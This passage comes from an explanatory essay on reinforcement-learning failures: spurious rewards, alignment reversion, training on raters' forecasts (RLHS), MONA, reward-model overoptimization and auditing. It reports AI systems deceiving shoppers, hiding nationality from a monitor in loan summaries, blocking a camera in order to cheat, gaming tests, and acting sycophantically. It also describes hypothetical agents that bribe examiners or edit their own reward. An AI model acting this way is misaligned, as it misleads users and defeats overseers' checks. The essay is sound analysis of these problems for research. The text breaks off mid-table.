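
But the arithmetic experiment does not show that memory explains the whole gain on MATH-500. The arithmetic problems already state the calculation, so a model gains little by choosing a better method, and if it writes code it can't run, it still has to do the arithmetic itself. Random rewards could therefore have failed on these problems even if they had helped on MATH-500 by encouraging a useful method.

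Wu and colleagues think clipping brings out memorized answers because the model already gives those answers a high probability. In the longer arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, so clipping limited how far that probability could rise or fall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favors memorization as the explanation, and identifies layers of the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall.

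### Does clipping matter?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-reward training with nearly the same settings and got a different result. Runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens at any point in training. If the model can improve without clipping, clipping isn't necessary for the gain.

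They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence, because the ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards. The total effect of steady pushes grows in proportion to the number of updates, while that of random pushes typically grows with the square root of that number. Steady pushes 17 times weaker than the random ones would therefore match their total after about 17² = 289 updates.

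Chen and colleagues think that a model benefits from random rewards if it is already strong on the training problems. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in 100 steps without clipping, before its training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model did not make similar gains. The Llama result shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen, but memorization could still contribute, since Chen and colleagues say that the models used to create this Llama had also been exposed to MATH-500 material.

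Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. If n of the 16 answers are correct, a perfect reward would give the correct ones a total credit, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

n(16 − n)/16

This is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards lose exactly this amount on average, so stronger models lose less. But the loss leaves correct answers with zero credit on average, whatever the model's ability. The theory can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

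The dispute remains open. Shao and colleagues still named clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision, two months after Chen's paper. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and coworkers, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers had measured them. All sides used fairly small models and short training runs, so the results are little evidence of how much reinforcement learning can teach at the scale leading laboratories use.

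### Returning to pretrained behavior

Pretraining may also affect what happens when developers train a model toward one behavior and later train it on something else. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to their pretrained behavior.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset in three parts, saved a copy after each part, and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (back). Training back gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. However, the two directions used different answers as targets, and the earlier copies' answers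 may have been easier to predict.

In a second, more informative experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples did better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline slowed after the initial fall, which was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

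Ji and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data behind each behavior. In their theory, the same disturbance changes a model's fit to a dataset roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as fine-tuning, further training would disturb the fine-tuned behavior about 10,000 times as much as the pretrained behavior. But the second experiment trained the models directly on bad examples, which would make any model worse. It shows that good behavior can be easy to reverse, but not that pretraining causes the reversal.

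A later test suggests a different cause. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability of the text in the new data and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently predicts. The behavior it predicts most strongly has the most to lose. In their simplest case, this part of the change is

rebound = −p · C(good) + (1 − p) · C(bad)

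Here p is the probability of good behavior, and C measures how narrow each kind of behavior is (0.25 for four equally likely options, 0.5 for two). If p = 0.9 and both values of C are 0.25, the rebound is −0.20, away from good behavior. If p = 0.1 with the same C values, it is +0.20, back toward good behavior. If p = 0.9 and the good behavior has only two equally likely options, the rebound strengthens to about −0.43.

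Huang and colleagues found reversals in both directions in experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment (in which narrow training causes broader bad behavior). In the safety experiments, less varied training data led to stronger reversals. Models that had lost a trained behavior also relearned it faster than they had first learned it. A pull toward pretraining would not by itself explain the faster relearning, which implies that the first round of fine-tuning left a trace.

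*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the elastic explanation to individual training examples. It attributes most of the reversion to examples that differ sharply from what the model would have predicted. If so, developers could preserve more of a model's earlier training by leaving those examples out.

### Comparison with the animals

The random-reward experiments resemble Timberlake and Lucas's pigeon experiments, in which much the same searching behavior appeared whether or not it affected the food. Very different rewards likewise increased the same habit in Qwen. In both cases, training amplified an existing tendency. The pigeons' tendency was probably largely inherited, while Qwen's came from text.

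The cause may also be different. Regular food seems to trigger a pigeon's search directly. A reward of 1 instead changes a language model's probabilities, and this makes code more likely only through clipping or some other feature of the training.

The comparison with instinctive drift is looser, because the pigs lost food by rooting, while Qwen's habit of using code raised its score. A similar habit would have lowered the score of one OLMo model, which got 21 percent of its answers right with code and 40 percent without. The models that lost their good behavior aren't examples of drift either, because they had received new training against it. A closer parallel would be a model that returned to an earlier behavior while developers were still rewarding the one they wanted.

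None of the random-reward training used a learned critic, because the rewards were coin flips and GRPO has no value function. These experiments are therefore evidence about the learner's prior dispositions, not about errors in a critic. They complicate the search for such errors, because a habit that grows during training with a reward model may not be one that the reward model scores higher. One way to check is to train a second copy of the language model on random rewards and see whether the habit grows there too. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including faulty rewards as a control in future studies.

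## Assistants trained on raters' forecasts of benefit

Someone who rates advice right after reading it has not acted on it yet, so the rating is a forecast of how much the advice will help. That forecast is often based mostly on the advice itself, so an answer can raise the rating without being useful. For example, a shop's chatbot can get a high rating by finding a customer a suitable television, or by wrongly saying that an unsuitable one has the features the customer wants.

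Researchers have proposed two opposite remedies. One is to have people rate an answer after they see its consequences. The other is to keep training on forecasts but stop the agent from learning which multi-step schemes succeed.

### A shopping assistant that pleases and misleads

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop in which a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products. The chatbot had a list of each product's price and eight features, but customers had to ask about the features. Each customer needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The list sometimes did not specify a feature, so the honest answer could be that the chatbot did not know. Two similar tasks involved restaurants and online courses.

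A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. After a conversation it chose a product or bought nothing, and it judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons per task for training. To check that the model was a reasonable stand-in for people, they had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and its choice matched the majority's in all ten.

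The researchers also scored how much each customer benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when $1,438 would have been enough scored 0.77. The table shows the results for assistants based on Llama-2-7B and trained with PPO, with ratings on the same scale, from −1 to 1.

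| What the assistant was trained on | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings given at once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after Llama-2-7B simulated the outcome | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and nothing else scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of the customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. They would have done better to buy nothing, yet they gave the chatbot almost the highest possible rating. As training went on, the ratings rose while the benefit fell. In one conversation, the assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. An assistant trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome said, correctly, that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

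In the hindsight versions shown here, customers learned only about the product they had bought, so false claims about other products could go undetected. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The assistant said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the assistant's statement was false. The customer would not have found out, because the $950 dishwasher did have adjustable racks.

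### Ratings from people before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, consulted one of two assistants based on Llama-3-8B, decided what to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

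| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

The first ratings were almost the same for both assistants, so a company that surveyed customers at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. The experiment shows that the harm was not limited to simulated customers. It can't show how often assistants mislead real shoppers, because the participants were not spending their own money and saw prewritten replies from only ten scenarios.

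### Why a simulated outcome can help

Liang and colleagues simulated consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and would expose people to bad advice. A simulated outcome is still predicted feedback, but the assistant can't influence the simulator's prediction with what it says, as it can a rater's expectations. Developers can leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that it predicts the result of the customer's choice from other information.

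Suppose no television in the shop meets a customer's requirement. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a benefit of 0. A false answer leads to a purchase with a benefit of −1, but the customer expects a benefit of 1 and rates the service accordingly. If the simulator wrongly reports 20 percent of the time that the television is suitable, the false answer scores an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which is still below the honest answer's 0. Lying would score higher only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time. This may be why training still worked when the much smaller Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes.

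Systematic errors in the simulator can still do harm. For example, if it consistently overrates one brand, the assistant can learn to steer customers toward that brand. The rater also considers the conversation when judging the outcome, so a persuasive answer may still have some influence on the rating.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the future a rater needs to see. Suppose a rater compares A and B after seeing N steps of their consequences. The probability of preferring A then lies between the two values of

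σ(β[R(A) − R(B) ± γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)])

Here R is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, and β sets how consistently the rater picks the better option. r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards on one step. The term after the ± accounts for everything the rater has not seen, and it shrinks as N grows. If γ = 0.9, β = 1, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the true difference is 1, a rater who saw everything would prefer A 73 percent of the time. The theorem guarantees only that the figure is between 48 and 89 percent after 20 steps, and between 72 and 74 percent after 50.

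The theorem assumes that raters judge what they have seen by its true reward, apart from random inconsistency, and that distant consequences matter little. It is therefore less reassuring about advice whose main harm comes late, such as a poor choice of pension. In the 2026 conference version, Liang and colleagues say that their result holds even if the outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. But the theorem has no term for a simulator's errors, so that claim depends on the separate argument that the assistant's words can't influence those errors.

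No standard conditioning experiment gives an animal this kind of influence over the prediction that trains it. A pigeon can affect whether grain arrives, but it can't earn grain by persuading the experimenter that it will behave well later. The closest animal case is Byrnes's worry, in his account of the salt-starved rats, that the cortex might learn to signal salt whenever the animal was short of it. That was a possible flaw in a hypothetical mechanism, and nobody has observed it in rats.

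### The case for measured outcomes

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI should learn mainly from the consequences of its actions. They object to "human prejudgement," in which an expert approves or rejects an action without seeing what it leads to. Their main concern is that this limits ability, because an agent can't discover a better strategy if its raters don't recognize it as better. They contrast this approach with AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

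For example, Silver and Sutton would reward a language tutor for exam results, or a health assistant for changes in the user's resting heart rate. People's reports can also count as outcomes. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which should be more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe. By this standard, a rating from a customer who has used the television is feedback from experience, and the simulated ratings are a compromise.

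Because no single measurement captures everything a user wants, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward with two levels. A neural network combines measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction adjusts the combination. If the agent began to do harm, people's distress would change what it was rewarded for. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene in such agents' actions, and that adjusting the reward this way would not guarantee alignment. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver's company is now pursuing the idea without pretraining or human data.

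In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes replies that agents can game measured outcomes too. A fitness assistant rewarded for the steps a wearable tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A Spanish tutor could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into reporting it. Byrnes thinks the second level would not help, because it only chooses among reward functions that are all dangerous.

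Using measured outcomes does not remove the learned critic either. As Byrnes points out, an agent that plans ahead typically uses its value function to judge a plan before carrying it out, and the outcome corrects the value function only afterward. That correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward.

These are thought experiments about agents far more capable than those of 2025, and Byrnes does not prove that every combination of measurements would be dangerous. He agrees that developers can, for now, notice bad behavior and change the reward, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

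### Training on forecasts on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give small experimental examples of agents gaming measured outcomes, and propose to prevent it by training on forecasts. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and the discounted rewards that come later. MONA credits the action only with

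r(now) + approval(now)

In MONA, approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be, made without seeing what happens. An action that prepares a later trick therefore gets no credit when the trick succeeds. Approval is a kind of value used as reward. Such a reward can make an ordinary agent stop at a step toward its goal, but a MONA agent never adds up approval over several steps, so it gains nothing by waiting there.

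In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for each test the program passed. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, without checking that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The prompt told the model it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little to learn.

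The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The correct decision matched the applicant's finances 70 percent of the time and their nationality every time, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

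The monitor seems to have had little effect. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it under ordinary training. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. As with Qwen's habit of writing code, an existing tendency influenced what the model learned.

The third experiment was a grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could push in two. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, and games lasted at most 50 steps, so the second box always added more points than the extra steps took away. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that agents using neural networks cheated in 91.5 percent of games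 after ordinary training and in none with MONA.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will generally not learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have found it. Silver and Sutton want agents to make such discoveries. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting, although he also thinks that long-term plans people can't understand are dangerous.

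How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on the forecast used as approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value function of the best policy, MONA learns a policy that is just as good. If it equals an expert's value function, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm.

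Heath replaced the exact forecasts in the grid game with those of a learned critic. The best agent never cheated, but it did what was intended in only 11.9 percent of games, compared with 99.9 percent for the agent trained on exact forecasts. It had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so it may have been too incompetent to cheat. Heath had also trained the critic to predict cheating, whereas MONA is supposed to work even if the overseer can't recognize cheating.

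### When a forecast is safer than an outcome

MONA would not fix the shopping assistant, because a false answer that raises its own rating takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. They suggest improving the overseer's judgment, and they warn against the remedy that Liang and colleagues chose. To show the danger, they repeated the loan experiment with MONA but based the approval of each summary on the decision a fixed model made from it. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone.

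This result is consistent with the shopping results because a different signal was wrong in each task. In the shopping task, the customer's forecast was unreliable, but the outcome was a sound measure because the chatbot could not change whether a television had 8K resolution. In the loan task, the outcome itself rewarded the use of nationality, so basing the approval on the outcome brought the problem back.

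An outcome is therefore the safer signal if it measures what people want, the agent can't interfere with the measurement, and mistakes are reversible. A forecast is safer if the agent could take a series of steps that defeats the measurement and makes the outcome look good, as the coding and grid agents did. This holds only if the overseer can judge each step and the agent can't easily mislead the overseer. An agent that can deceive its overseer and tamper with the results would be unsafe to train on either signal alone.

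Farquhar and colleagues also describe signals between the two. The most cautious overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive one might approve any action that seems useful, consult a prediction market, or simulate the rest of the task. The researchers expect agents to earn more reward and become less safe as approval depends more on outcomes, but their experiments cover only a few points on this scale.

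## Models that exploit the errors of a reward model

Some reward models err in a consistent direction, because they credit features that merely accompanied good answers or because some answers misled the raters. But random errors that average out to zero can also distort training. Training favors the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it. The very highest-scoring answers are usually both good and overrated.

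### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question, and their true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score for each answer is its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55.

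Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When quality and error have equal variances, quality makes up half of the winner's score on average, so the winner's quality averages 1.77. That is much better than the average of 0 from choosing at random, but below the 2.51 from choosing by true quality. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winner would average 5.61 in score and only 1.12 in quality.

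As long as the errors are normally distributed, choosing from more answers still improves quality. If the errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large ones are more common, choosing from more answers can lower quality. This could happen if the same reward model also overrated one answer in a thousand by an extra 10 points, regardless of its quality.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's score, with rare large errors | Winner's quality, with rare large errors |
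|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |

With 1,000 answers, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has the extra 10 points, and an answer with those points is almost always selected. Going from 100 answers to 1,000 therefore nearly doubles the selected answer's score and lowers its quality. If the errors had no upper limit and a heavy enough tail, searching through enough answers would bring the selected answer's quality back down toward the average.

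### Value functions and learned simulations

Some reinforcement learning programs make the same mistake with their own estimates. In Q-learning, the program estimates a value for each action and uses the highest estimate in the next situation as part of its learning target:

target = r + γ · max Q(next situation, action)

Suppose the next situation offers ten actions that are all worth 0, and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. Bootstrapping then passes this excess back to earlier situations. If this happened at every step with γ = 0.9, the average estimate x would rise until x = 0.9(x + 1.54), which is about 14, even though the actions earn nothing.

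In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy called the double estimator. The program keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experiences, chooses the best action with one set, and takes that action's value from the other. An error that made an action look best in the first set is unlikely to recur in the second, so in the ten-action example the estimate averages 0, the true value.

The double estimator can overcorrect when the actions differ in value. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, with the same errors as before, the highest estimate averages 1.20 and the double estimator averages 0.76. The double estimator falls below 1 because it picks the worse action 24 percent of the time. It also needs two sets of errors that are at least partly independent, which is hard to arrange if both sets come from the same data.

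When an agent acts on an overestimate, the result usually corrects it, but not if the agent is training inside a learned simulation, a model that predicts how the world will respond to each action. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent this way to dodge fireballs in a level based on the game *Doom*. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. An agent trained in the least random version of the simulation survived about 2,100 time steps in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game. When the researchers made the simulation more random, its errors became harder to exploit, and the best agent survived about 1,090 steps in the real game.

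Learned simulations have since become much more accurate. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in *Minecraft* after learning only from recorded play and from practice in its own simulation. Its developers still penalized the policy for moving too far from one that imitated the recorded players. Developers of language models use a similar penalty.

### The rise and fall of true quality

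Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this problem in language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect on the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure true quality. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

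They measured how far a language model had drifted from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it. Choosing the best of 100 answers corresponds to a drift of about 3.6. With d as the square root of the drift, the gain in quality from choosing the best of n answers was close to

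d(α − βd)

and the gain from reinforcement learning was close to d(α − β log d). α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors take over. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned very little.

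Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed, independent errors alone would not have produced the fall. The fall may have happened partly because training changes what the reward model has to judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that strong optimization moves a policy toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

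### What recent models exploit

In newer experiments, true quality sometimes levels off without falling much. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models built from either Qwen or Llama, and measured true quality with two larger reward models. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality. But quality never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak, which they attribute to the penalty for drift.

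The two reward models were about equally accurate and learned from the same pool of comparisons, but the policies exploited them in opposite ways. The researchers asked the policies roughly 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that did not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97 to 100 percent of their answers, up from 83 to 95 percent before this training. Those trained against the Llama-based one did so in only 17 to 30 percent, but they also left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

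Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen-based one gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama-based one came to favor answers that avoided the question but seemed diligent. Both also failed to penalize answers that agreed with a user's mistake, but training did not make these answers more common, because they scored about the same as answers that disagreed.

Models that evaluate other models' answers can also exploit their own training signal. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., January 2026) describes training a model to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better one. The model could often choose correctly for bad reasons, so the researchers added a reward for critiques that resembled a human reviewer's. At first they measured how many of the reviewer's points the critique covered, and the model learned to write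 too many points. They switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points. After longer training, the model began repeating identical critiques, which raised the reward for its critiques while the reward for correct choices fell. The researchers then told the language model that measured the resemblance to check for repetition first.

In another case from the same month, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologizing until its training collapsed.

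### When exploited errors return as training data

One remedy is to collect new judgments of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, again using a larger reward model in place of people. The gap between score and true quality shrank each round, but by less after the third, and some of it remained. The most reliable approach was to train the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from its original version each round. Policies that continued from an earlier, overoptimized version often failed to recover.

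Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeatedly retraining a reward model can instead make its errors worse, a process they call alignment collapse. Once a policy exploits an error, its answers become the reward model's next training data, and learning from this narrow selection can reinforce the error. A policy that took the retraining into account would avoid answers whose scores were about to fall, but ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed.

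Their proposed correction adds a term to each answer's score. For a reward model trained to match known quality, a simplified version is

corrected score = score − γ · (score − quality) · G

Here γ sets the strength of the correction, and G measures how much one training step on the answer would change its score. If an answer scores 0.9 but its true quality is 0.2, and γ and G are both 1, the corrected score is 0.2. In practice nobody knows the true quality, so a second version of the correction estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update.

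Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds, then compared the answers with those of a model trained without the correction. When there was no tie, another language model preferred the first version's answers 63.2 percent of the time and the second version's 54.6 percent. The second comparison is fairer, because the first version used the true preferences when choosing which answers to train on, while ordinary training did not. It shows a small advantage. Neither comparison directly shows that errors had grown from round to round in the language model. The clearest evidence of such growth comes from a much simpler simulation, in which the policy approached the best action and then drifted away.

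The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Wolf and colleagues kept all the old comparisons, trained a new reward model in each round and restarted the policy. Gauthier and colleagues updated the same policy continuously, and in their language experiment they updated only the final layer of the reward model. In their simulation, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Fresh judgments can therefore help a great deal, but only if the reward model can learn from them and the policy has not drifted too far.

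### Limits on drift

The usual way to limit drift is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, because quality depended on how far the policy had drifted, regardless of the size of the penalty. Stopping early can keep quality near its peak, but it does not reduce the reward model's errors.

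A penalty can also fail if the errors have heavy tails, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it at 1,000. Raising that answer's probability to 1 percent adds about 10 to the average score but increases the drift by only about 0.08. With heavy enough tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score this way without being any better than the starting model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty is much safer.

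How much drift to allow depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model of training with normally distributed quality, that the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the drift allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. If σ = 1, a drift of 3.6 limits the gain to about 2.7, just above the 2.51 that a perfect judge would get by picking the best of 100 answers.

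If pM = 1,000, the comparisons limit the gain to about 3.9, however much drift the developers allow. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise that limit only to about 5.4. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the drift limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results. The theorem limits how much a policy can gain, but it does not by itself imply that quality will fall if the policy drifts further.

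### Audits

Another approach is to check whether a high score is deserved. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained one model to find answers that the reward model overrated and, at the same time, an auditor to recognize such answers from the reward model's internal activity. They then trained a new policy on the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the auditor's confidence that the answer was genuine. With a power of 2, a score of 0.9 becomes about 0.71 if the auditor's confidence is 0.89, but only about 0.04 if it is 0.21.

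The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. An answer is sycophantic if the model drops a correct claim when the user disagrees, and a coding task is gamed if the model exploits the visible tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophantic answers (%) | Helpfulness score | Gamed coding tasks (%) | Coding problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
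| No remedy | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Penalty for drift | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits found | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The penalty for drift reduced both kinds of exploitation but also made the model less useful. The auditor reduced them further with almost no loss of usefulness, but the audited model still gamed coding tasks nearly five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. The auditor is also a learned critic with errors of its own, and the researchers did not update it while they trained the final policy. They argue that it can withstand ordinary training because it learned from a model that was trained to evade it. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length were poor at detecting gamed code, so an auditor may miss kinds of exploitation that it was not trained on.

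Developers can also audit a random sample of answers with a more trustworthy measure. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an audited answer received its true quality as reward, minus a fine if the reward model had overrated it too much. The researchers varied how often they audited and adjusted the fine so that the chance of an audit multiplied by the size of the fine stayed the same. Judges preferred the trained model to its starting version 66.6 percent of the time without audits, 67.2 percent with heavy fines on 2 percent of answers, and 71.4 percent with light fines on 20 percent. Rare, heavy fines may work poorly because a few fined answers dominate each update.

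In the same experiment, two common remedies did worse than no audits. A length penalty reduced the figure to 60.4 percent, and using the lower of two reward models' scores reduced it to 61.4 percent. Like the double estimator, the second remedy relies on two sets of estimates, but it doesn't help with errors that both reward models share.

### Supernormal stimuli

In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen studied animals that preferred an exaggerated imitation to the real thing. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

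A preference for larger eggs does an oystercatcher little harm in an ordinary nest, where no egg is extremely large. But the preference continues beyond the range of sizes in which it is useful. The feeding robot's reward model had the same flaw, since its score kept rising as the spoon moved past the person's mouth.

In this comparison, the reward model corresponds to the bird and the policy to whoever makes the eggs. An oystercatcher chooses among the few objects it comes across, and it would never have encountered the giant egg if an experimenter had not made one. Policy training generates a very large number of answers and makes the highest-scoring kinds more common, so it is much more likely to find a reward model's rare errors.

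Something like this search occurs in nature when another organism benefits from the error. A common cuckoo chick's begging call sounds like a whole brood, so its foster parents bring more food. Natural selection produced the call over many generations by favoring chicks whose calls brought more food, and host species can evolve defenses in return. By contrast, the Brelands' pigs and the pigeons in the omission experiments were distracted by coins and lit keys, ordinary objects that had become attractive through training. Nobody had searched for the versions that would distract the animals most.

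## What the cases share and where animals and trained models differ

In most of these failures, a learner keeps pursuing something that has accompanied reward and ends up with less of what it needs or its trainer wants. The failures have several causes, which need different remedies. For example, new judgments can correct a reward model that overrates an answer, but they would not help the simulated pigeon, which loses food even when all its estimates are correct.

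### Four kinds of fault

A prediction of reward can be wrong, or it can be right and still lead to the wrong action. A training signal can reward a step toward a goal as if the step were the goal. A disposition the learner had before training can also outweigh what the training rewards. The table gives the main fault in each of the nine cases.

| Case | Main fault | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
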